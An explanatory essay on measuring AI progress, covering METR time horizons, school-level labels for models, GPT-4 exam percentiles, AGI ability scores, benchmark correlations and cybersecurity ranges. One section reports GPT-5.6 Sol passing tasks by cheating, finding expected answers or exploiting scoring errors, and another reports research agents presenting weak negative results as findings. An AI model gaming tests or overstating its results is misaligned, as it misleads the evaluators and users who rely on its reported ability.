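Companies' own work gives lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, well short of a 16-hour horizon. Part of the gap may be because OpenAI estimated times for its own researchers, who know their projects and would finish sooner than METR's contractors. Horizons in other fields also differ greatly from those in software, although METR has found similar exponential growth in those fields.

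### The choice of curve

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the regularization, a penalty on extreme values, that it used when fitting the curves. According to METR's note on its modelling assumptions (2026), the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. Opus 4.6's horizon, first published as 14.5 hours, fell to about 12. The table's values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 date from January and would also be somewhat lower now. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at 131 days per doubling, so the error hardly affects the long trend, but it matters when comparing two models released a couple of months apart.

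A deeper problem is the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and refits the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a flexible curve. In the refit, tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes, but the assumption is close to correct outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

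The best models crossed that easy stretch in the 21 months between GPT-4, which had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and o1, which had one of about 40 minutes. Some of the fast growth in horizons during that period may reflect how little difficulty rises with task length in that range, rather than unusually fast gains in ability.

METR's published defence of its curves covers only the trend over time. METR tried fitting straight-line and hyperbolic trends to models up to March 2025, but an exponential fitted much better. It rejects a trend that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because estimates of the ceiling are very unreliable when based on only the early part of such a curve.

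### Success half the time

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is far too low a bar, because the main trouble with these systems is unreliability, which a graph of 50% success does not address. A model that had saturated METR's suite at 50% would still have plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%.

The tasks a model can complete 80% of the time are much shorter than those it can complete 50% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Opus 4.5's was nearly 11 times shorter on the original task suite, and METR's first figures for Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%. So the best model of February 2026 could do one-hour tasks about 80% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had managed them half the time a year before. In *The Most Important Charts in AI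 are Wrong*, Naam gives a higher 80% horizon of 4 hours for Mythos Preview, but he puts the comparable figure for real work at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after making his own adjustments to the OpenAI figure.

METR responds that the threshold hardly changes the trend. In the original paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and one broken task could distort the result. Extending Opus 4.5's fitted curve to 99% would give a horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure reflects the shape of the curve more than the model's ability.

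A 50% success rate is an average, and a model can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks fall into the first group can rely on the model for those.

This mixture helps explain the wide gap between the two horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether agents might fail at a constant rate, as radioactive atoms decay. If an agent ran the same risk of failure in every minute of human working time, its 80% horizon would be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, but the actual figure is 27. The difference suggests that some short tasks are hard for models and some long ones are easy, so human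 time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing it, such as by finding the expected answers or exploiting an error in the scoring program. Before calculating a horizon, METR searches the runs for such cheating, and people review the suspicious ones. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, the result depended on how METR counted these runs. The horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and an intermediate treatment gave 71 hours. Metavert reports that METR said it could not produce a robust figure.

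The choice of rule can matter this much because the curve is so shallow. If Sol's curve had the same slope as Opus 4.5's, the three horizons would correspond to success rates of about 45%, 70% and 84% on 16-hour tasks. The highest rate is less than twice the lowest, but the longest horizon is 24 times the shortest. That is more than four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days each. The two longer horizons are also far beyond the longest tasks METR could use to check them.

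No rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated is clearly correct. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have done the work honestly, while counting them as successes treats a flaw in the test as an ability. Leaving them out removes many of the model's likely failures if it cheats mostly on tasks it cannot do. Counting them as failures gives the lowest figure, which is the most relevant one for users who want the work done, since a program that only passes its tests by cheating is of no use to them.

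### The new tasks of November 2026

METR published new evaluations on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at programming.

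One of the new tasks was to design an AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then scored. They found none of the models' designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like these partly address the complaint about clean, automatically marked work, but their results depend on the marker's judgement.

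## Comparing AI with school and university levels

METR measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people to do it. A far more popular comparison describes the model itself by level of schooling, likening one model to a schoolchild, the next to a college student and the next to someone with a PhD.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known comparison in 2024. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he likened GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years, and he expected another of the same size by 2027, which might bring models as smart as PhDs or experts.

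Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made a similar forecast at Dartmouth College in June 2024 (Golec, 2024, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*). According to Digital Trends, she called GPT-3 "toddler-level", compared GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and said PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks" was still to come. When asked how soon, she suggested a year and a half, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*.

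OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used different labels when he launched GPT-5 in August 2025, comparing GPT-3 with a high school student, GPT-4 with a college student and GPT-5 with a PhD-level expert (BBC, *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*). Murati had limited her forecast to specific tasks, but Altman claimed GPT-5 had expertise "in any topic" (Fortune, *GPT-5 is finally here*, 2025).

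Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the most recent version of this comparison in February 2026. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said models had gone from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student and were beginning to do PhD-level and professional work. He added that the frontier was a little uneven and that programming was further ahead.

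| Model | Aschenbrenner | Murati | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Preschooler | – | – |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Elementary-school pupil | Toddler | High school student |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Smart high-schooler | Smart high-schooler | College student |
| GPT-5 (2025) | – | – | PhD-level expert |

Three people compared GPT-3 to a toddler, a child of about eight and a teenager respectively, and two of them were running OpenAI, the company that made it.

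### What "at the level of" can mean

Saying that a model is at the level of a lawyer may mean that it passes the bar exam, outscores some share of test takers, matches the average mark of some group, or can do a lawyer's job. People easily treat these claims as interchangeable because they tend to go together in a person, but any of them can be true of a model while the others are false.

A model passes an exam by reaching the pass mark, so if nine candidates in ten pass, it can pass and still rank below most of them. Its percentile depends on who else took the exam. GPT-4 got 4 out of 5 on AP Calculus BC, which American high-school pupils take for college credit. That is a good grade, but only about average among the candidates, who are mostly strong at mathematics.

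Matching an average is also a weak claim because the model may get different questions right. It can equal the average mark of 15-year-olds while failing questions that most of them answer correctly, if it makes up the marks on questions that most of them get wrong.

Passing a professional exam is also different from doing the job. A good 50-year-old lawyer might well fail the bar exam without revising, and a model that passes it may never detect that a client has left something out.

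### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results for more than 30 exams and tests. OpenAI did not train the model specifically for these exams, and tested it using the same format, scoring and images as the real ones. Some questions had appeared in the training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. The table shows each score's percentile among human candidates.

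| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 31st–33rd | 99th–100th |
| GRE Verbal (graduate school admission) | 63rd | 99th |
| Uniform Bar Exam | About 10th | About 90th |
| SAT Math (college admission) | 70th | 89th |
| AP Calculus BC | 0–7th | 43rd–59th |
| GRE Writing | 54th | 54th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 4th–8th | 45th–66th |
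| AMC 10 (the same contest, for younger pupils) | 10th–19th | 6th–12th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | Below 5th | Below 5th |

The model's results varied across subjects in a way that would be unusual for a pupil. It outscored nearly everyone in a biology olympiad but scored in the bottom quarter in English literature. It also ranked higher on the mathematics contest for older pupils than on the one for younger pupils, though OpenAI warns that it had to extrapolate both mathematics percentiles.

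Its AMC 10 score was 30 out of 150. The contest has 25 questions with five options each and gives six points for a correct answer, so random guessing would also average 30. A question left blank earns 1.5 points, so an empty paper would have scored 37.5.

The measured progress between the two models also depends on the exam. GPT-4 scored 80 percentile points higher than its predecessor on the bar exam, the same on GRE Writing and AP English Literature, and slightly lower on AMC 10. "Smart high-schooler" fairly describes only the better half of the results in the table.

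### One bar exam score, four percentiles

The bar exam result became the most famous of these. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI placed in the top 10% of test takers without explaining how it calculated the percentile. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find out how OpenAI had arrived at that figure.

The organisation that writes the bar exam does not publish percentiles. The claim that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile most likely came from a chart for a February sitting in Illinois, where a score of 300 is at about that level. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers. The median score was about 264 in a February sitting, compared with 282 in a July one. On the July chart, GPT-4's score is at the 68th percentile.

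Even the July group includes people retaking the exam, so Martínez used national figures to estimate the spread of scores among first-time candidates, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Martínez then repeated the comparison for only those who had passed.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th | – | – |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
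| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

The last whole-exam figure is a range because the paper's abstract and table differ slightly. All the figures in the table refer to the same score of 298. The bottom row shows how GPT-4 compared with newly qualified lawyers. It was about average overall and poor at essays. Martínez got the same multiple-choice score when he reran that half of the exam, but he found problems in how the original testers had marked the essays, so even the 15th percentile is uncertain.

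The correction does not change GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, which came out the year before and scored only 213 on the same exam. But it removes the suggestion that GPT-4 was better at law than nine in ten lawyers. Martínez adds that the exam is a doubtful guide to legal work even for people, because it covers general principles rather than any one state's law, and practising lawyers do not answer multiple-choice questions.

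### Comparisons with children and teenagers

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, allows AI to be compared with students who did not choose to take the test. The OECD report *Putting AI to the test* found that GPT-3.5 solved 35% of a set of PISA mathematics tasks in November 2022 and GPT-4 solved 40% in March 2023. The students averaged 51%. Both models beat the average student in reading and science.

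GPT-4 scored at the 89th percentile on SAT Math and, in the same month, below the average 15-year-old on PISA mathematics. AI has almost certainly caught up with 15-year-olds in mathematics since then. Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which a system that struggles with school problems would be unlikely to do.

*HumBEL* (2024) makes a more detailed comparison, using a clinical exam from speech therapy. Sicilia, Gates and Alikhani had a licensed speech-language pathologist give the exam, which is normally used for people aged 5 to 21, to two versions of GPT-3.5. The exam's tables convert each score into the age at which a typical person gets that score. The researchers removed the pictures and gave the models the questions as text.

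| Part of the exam | InstructGPT (2022) | ChatGPT (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the two words that go together best | 3 years 2 months | 14 years 7 months |
| The same, without the rule for stopping early | 7 years 5 months | 14 years 7 months |
| Making a sentence from given words | Over 21 years | – |
| Repeating a sentence | Over 21 years | – |
| Social use of language | Under 3 years | Under 3 years |

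Under the stopping rule, the examiner ends the word-pair test after four wrong answers in a row. The pairs get harder as the test goes on, so the rule spares a child pointless questions. But InstructGPT failed on easy pairs such as "shirt" and "jacket" and succeeded on hard ones such as "copious" and "teem". It scored 3% with the rule and 50% without it, which raised its age-equivalent score by more than four years.

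Sicilia and colleagues warn against reading any of these figures as a model's intellectual age, and the results are also old. The best evidence on how current models handle tasks that people find easy is Humanity's First Exam, the Google test discussed earlier. The top models rarely fail on a single attempt but are less consistent over repeated attempts. That is still a big improvement on confusing shirts with jackets. A five-year-old can retell the gist of a story heard the day before, but GPT-5 scored zero for that kind of memory in a 2025 assessment of human-like abilities.

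### Why equal scores can mean different things

Exams work on people because human abilities are correlated. Suppose exam marks and skill at advising clients have a correlation of 0.7 among law candidates, and both follow a bell curve. Someone two standard deviations above average on the exam will, on average, be 0.7 × 2, or 1.4, standard deviations above average at advising clients. The standard deviation around that figure is √(1 − 0.7²), or 0.71. This person has only about a 2.5% chance of being worse than the average candidate at advising clients, so examiners can leave client work out of the exam and still learn a good deal about it.

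The 0.7 in this example would describe people, and it may not hold for a system that learned by predicting text. Putting GPT-4's exam mark into the same formula would give a precise-looking estimate of its skill with clients, but without evidence to support it.

A second problem affects even the skills that the exam does test. Psychologists say that a question has *measurement invariance* if test takers of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whichever group they belong to:

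P(correct | ability, child) = P(correct | ability, model)

In terms of the ECI formula, the question must have the same difficulty and slope for children as for models. The word-pair test fails this condition badly. If 40 pairs are ordered by difficulty for children, a child might get the 20 easiest right and a model the 20 hardest. Both would score 50% and receive the same age, but the score would describe the child well and the model hardly at all.

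Repeating a sentence is an even clearer case. A child hears the sentence once and has to remember it, so the exercise measures short-term memory. A language model still has the sentence in its input while it writes the answer and can copy it, so InstructGPT's adult-level score on this exercise is very weak evidence about memory. Martínez makes a similar point about the bar exam, which people take without books, while a model has absorbed much of the relevant text in training.

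The mismatch can also lower models' scores. The social part of the clinical exam includes items on gestures and starting a conversation, which a text chatbot cannot show. Without those items, ChatGPT's score rose from 45% to 60%. InstructGPT's rose from 39% to 48%, which was still far from normal for people of any age.

### How fast is preschool to high school in four years?

A preschooler is about 4 years old and a smart high-schooler about 17. By Aschenbrenner's labels, AI advanced the equivalent of 13 years in four, a little over three times as fast as a child. This rate is calculated from his labels, not from a measurement of AI's abilities.

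The other speakers' labels imply different rates of improvement for the same models. GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out 2.8 years apart. The ages below are rough midpoints.

| Labels | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Years of growth | Growth per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | 2 | 17 | 15 | 5.4 |
| Aschenbrenner | 8 | 17 | 9 | 3.2 |
| Altman | 16 | 20 | 4 | 1.4 |

The fastest rate is almost four times the slowest, and the whole difference comes from the choice of words. Extending each line for four years after GPT-4 gives an age of 38 with Murati's labels, 30 with Aschenbrenner's and 26 with Altman's. It isn't clear that a straight line is right. Going from 4 to 17 multiplies the age by 4.25, and if the age grew by the same factor over the next four years, the model of 2027 would be 72.

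Better data would not fix the calculation, because a year of age does not correspond to a fixed amount of ability. In the part of the clinical exam where InstructGPT had to make sentences from given words, it scored 85%, 90% and 94% with three different phrasings of the instructions. The corresponding ages were 12 years 7 months, 15 years 1 month and more than 21 years 5 months. The first five-point gain added two and a half years to the age, and the next four points added more than six. People's scores on such a test level off as they grow up, so a few points near the top cover many years.

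The same exam also gives growth rates for two real models released about a year apart. On word pairs, ChatGPT scored 11 years 5 months higher than InstructGPT with the stopping rule and 7 years 2 months higher without it. In social use of language, both models scored below the bottom of the scale, so no growth was visible. These are all correct readings of the exam's tables, but no single figure can be taken as the speed at which the models developed.

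### Ten abilities instead of one level

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make the comparison with people more rigorous. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. They give each ability 10 points and test it with tasks adapted from those used on people.

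| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Separate scores for each ability are much more informative than a label like "college student" or "PhD-level". GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new memories. A person with that profile would probably struggle to keep a job.

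The scores for each ability are more useful than the totals, because three of the ten abilities did not improve at all between the two models. The total rose by 30 points in 29 months, and at that rate the remaining 43 points would take until early 2029. But a model that scores zero on memory storage can't get more than 90 points, even if it is perfect at everything else.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to taking a plain average because it lets strong subjects make up for weak ones. Human abilities depend on each other, and an extreme weakness in one usually impairs a person's functioning as a whole. The paper instead compares models under averages with different exponents. The usual way to calculate such an average is to raise each score to a power *p*, average the results and take the *p*th root. With the ten scores as fractions of 1, *p* = 1 gives the published totals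 of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. Lowering *p* to 0.5 penalises weak scores and reduces the totals to about 15% and 49%. As *p* approaches zero, both totals fall to zero because of the missing memory.

Depending on the method, GPT-5 was therefore about twice as close to an educated adult as GPT-4, three times as close, or no closer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological theory was fixed in advance, but the people applying it to machines still choose how to adapt the tests, weight the abilities and combine the scores. They should at least disclose those choices.

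Hendrycks and colleagues also make clear that their score measures mental abilities that educated people commonly have and is not meant to predict which jobs AI can do.

### "PhD-level" as a claim about research

"PhD-level" is a fair description of how the best models do on exams, since they correctly answer nearly all of the doctorate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. But a PhD certifies that its holder has done original research, which these questions don't test.

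Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested that directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, but not the paper itself. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, extra credits for experiments and full web access. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

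The agents did all the engineering without human help. Both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers complained of unprincipled data choices and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

The logs show how the agents failed. They started with ideas close to the researchers' own, then rejected them after trials on small hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They put their drafts through dozens of rounds of AI review, responded mostly by adding caveats, and never got an acceptance. Their papers also exceeded the length limits, which would have disqualified them anyway.

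Two papers are a small sample, and there was no human control group. A PhD student with six days might also have produced something unpublishable, since the original researchers had worked on their questions for months. But a lack of time doesn't seem to have held the agents back. They finished with hours to spare and had spent less than half of their budget for using the model.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the AI reviewers also refused to accept the drafts, which makes bias a less likely explanation for the rejections. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness produced similar results.

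Other AI-written papers have done better under blind review, in which the reviewers don't know who wrote the paper. One of three manuscripts from the AI system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. ACL, a major language-technology conference, accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, after people had helped to prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues give these results little weight, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Conference decisions are also very inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. This is also a reason to be cautious about a single rejection, though bad luck is a less likely explanation here because the reviewers gave low scores and were confident in them.

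In 2026, AI models performed at "PhD level" when answering hard science questions and doing much of the programming that research involves. In these two trials, however, they lacked the PhD-level judgement needed to turn experiments into a result. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the work with more papers and newer models, including Fable 5.

### What the labels get right

All the speakers rank the models in the same, correct order. METR's time horizons also give this order, as does the ECI for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The ages attached to school and university labels don't need to be evenly spaced if the labels are only used to rank models.

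Ordinary people can also learn something true from the labels. Most would learn little from hearing that a model went from 126 to 150 on an index. But someone who hears "from schoolchild to student" will correctly expect the newer model to handle essays, programs and exam questions that the older one couldn't.

Aschenbrenner was more careful than many of the people who repeat him. He called comparisons with human intelligence "difficult and flawed", and he described GPT-2's output as what would have been impressive *for a preschooler*, which is a claim about how it struck people at the time. School labels are more of a problem when they are used to support a forecast. Lawfare calls the high-schooler comparison the first "leap of faith" in his argument, because it serves as the baseline for what follows. His projection rests mainly on growth in computing power and better methods, but readers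 are left to judge from the school labels how much another jump of that size would improve AI, and the labels are not reliable enough for that.

### Replacing a label with a description

A more useful statement names the task, the people in the comparison, the conditions and what went wrong. For GPT-4 and the law, it could read:

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam without being specially trained for it. That is about average for people who pass on their first attempt. GPT-4 did better than most of them on the multiple-choice questions and worse than most on the essays. The exam did not include any work for real clients.

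And for research:

In 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for six days on each of two unpublished machine-learning questions. It did all the programming unaided, but researchers who had spent months on the same questions scored its papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent abandoned its best ideas early and spent less than half of its model budget.

Both descriptions are longer than "PhD-level", but someone could check whether they are wrong, and a lawyer or a research manager can use them to decide which parts of the work to monitor. To support a claim about pace with the second description, the same reviewers would have to assess a later model's answers to the same questions. That is already becoming difficult, because one of the two papers is now public and a newer model may have been trained on it.

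## How widely the gains are spread

The claim that "AI is improving across the board" can mislead in the same way as the label "PhD-level", which fits a model's science exams but not its research. Checking such a claim starts with a list of fields, written before looking at any scores so that it doesn't fill up with successes. The next step is to look for a series in each field, meaning results on the same test, under similar conditions, from at least two dates. Rates of improvement matter as well as levels, since a field that is far behind may be catching up or falling further back. A field without a series should stay on the list as a blank, because the measured fields alone can show only that AI is improving at everything that has a good test.

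A reasonable list for 2026 would include science and mathematics questions, programming, cybersecurity, computer use, vision, driving, household robots, persuasion and writing.

### Scores that rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, which is the best argument that the gains are widely spread. Epoch AI ranked models on each of its main benchmarks and compared the rankings in pairs. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the median correlation was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. So a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in programming almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

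Principal component analysis measures how far one number per model can stand in for all its scores. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, known as the first component, and calculates how much of the total variation that sum accounts for. If there are *K* benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the share is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

With five unrelated benchmarks, *r* is 0 and the share is 20%. If *r* is 0.9, the share is 92%.

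Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) analysed the scores behind the ECI, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. Only one other component stood out from random noise, and only slightly. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title calls this component "Claudiness". Epoch filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

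Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a much higher share, 90%, using 19 models and five tests. Among people, the first component of a set of mental tests typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation. But Krakauer's five tests are all written questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, a narrower range than Epoch's.

Krakauer also tracked the first component's share of the variation over time on four of the tests. It was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months and 64% after reasoning models arrived. He interprets the fall as growing specialisation, which may be right, but the 64% comes from only four models. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variation whatever the scores were. Krakauer calls conclusions from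 such small samples provisional.

### Why a shared trend can hide unequal gains

Suppose a company releases three models with these scores:

| Model | Programming | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 52 |
| C | 80 | 54 |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1, and one component explains all the variation once both are put on a common scale, as is usual, even though programming improved by 60 points and writing by 4. Correlation measures whether two scores move together, regardless of how far each one moves.

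The correlation between tests also depends on the range of models compared. Height and vocabulary are closely correlated among children aged 3 to 15, because both grow with age, but the correlation nearly disappears among ten-year-olds. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. METR's results run from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

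A high correlation is also compatible with two explanations. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything they do, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" explanation, or they may have many unrelated abilities that developers improve together because customers want them all, which it calls "contingent". The difference matters most for skills that nobody tests. These should improve with the rest if the deep explanation is right, but only when a developer works on them if the contingent one is. Epoch treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

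### Nine fields compared

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the group's task-length measure beyond its own software tasks. METR estimated how long people need for the questions in nine existing benchmarks, then calculated 50% horizons from published scores. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed a typical slope for the curve, so some of the estimates are rough. The table combines METR's results with newer ones.

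| Field | Level | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics, programming | Horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more (2025) | Doubling every 2–6 months |
| Cybersecurity | Nearly all tasks of 8 to 12 hours (spring 2026) | Doubling every 8 months, then every 4.7, then faster |
| Computer use | 83.5% on tasks of about two minutes; 20.6% on tasks of about 1.6 hours (June 2026) | Similar to software up to March 2025 |
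| Driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Vision | 67% on questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes (an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | No good series |
| Household robots | 12% of tasks (2026) | No good series |
| Persuasion, writing | No common measure | No good series |

None of the fields that METR studied showed growth clearly slower than exponential, but the rates differ widely. The time horizon for software doubles every four months, which makes it eight times longer after a year, while the horizon for driving doubles every 20 months and grows by about half in a year. The ratio between the two therefore grows about fivefold every year.

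METR expects these results to make AI look better than it is, partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to score and because people may build them in fields where they expect progress soon. The benchmarks barely cover management or nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

**Computer use.** In March 2025, horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were about 50 times shorter than those for software and science questions. They were doubling at a similar rate, so they were about two years behind. The main test, OSWorld, consisted of simple tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of them, and Epoch AI put the best systems of the time at a little over 40%. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on a revised version of the test.

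That month XLANG Lab and its collaborators published a much harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), with 108 tasks that take people a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and respond to a message that arrives halfway through. Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks. It earned 54.8% of the available points, which works out to about 43% on the tasks it failed. The agents could click and type well enough, but they forgot constraints, guessed when they should have asked the user, and spent under 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

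METR's shortcut gives a rough horizon for this score. The odds of failure were 0.794 / 0.206, or 3.9 to 1, on tasks of about 96 minutes. If those odds grow 1.8-fold with each doubling of task length, as METR assumed in 2025, success and failure are equally likely at about 20 minutes. With a shallower curve like Claude Opus 4.5's, that point falls at about 10 minutes. The best software horizons in spring 2026 were 12 to 16 hours or more, so the computer-use horizon was roughly 35 to 100 times shorter. The estimate treats all the tasks as equally long, and the test's designers deliberately chose awkward situations. Still, it suggests that computer use has improved about as fast as software without closing the gap.

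**Cybersecurity.** The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, keeps its own record of how long a task models can complete. It uses self-contained hacking problems, a success rate of 80% and a fixed limit on how much text a model can process per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The earlier estimate implies not quite threefold growth in a year, and the later one almost sixfold. Leaving out any one model kept the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

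Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could not say by how much. Its suite had six tasks of eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Experts had timed only a little over a third of the suite, and the other task lengths were estimates.

AISI also builds ranges, which are simulated company networks for models to attack. In spring 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. A much harder range, Zero Energy, followed in December. It had stronger security and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs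 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though no passwords. The network also had no human defenders, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). When one generation of models never solves a range and the next always does, that shows a big advance, but we can't calculate a doubling time from it.

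AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also suggests that the gains are broad, describing rapid improvement in every field the institute tested. Models' average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. On biology questions, models far outscored people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38%. AISI adds that knowledge alone doesn't make a model as useful in a laboratory as a human researcher.

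**Vision and robots.** Task length is a poor measure of ability with video. METR reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about clips shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If accuracy kept falling that slowly, it would reach 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, which tells us little about the model's visual ability. On other tests, length made almost no difference, probably because a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video. For household robots, Margondai and colleagues cite a 12% success rate on real tasks from the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index. That is very low, but we can't tell from one figure how fast robots are improving.

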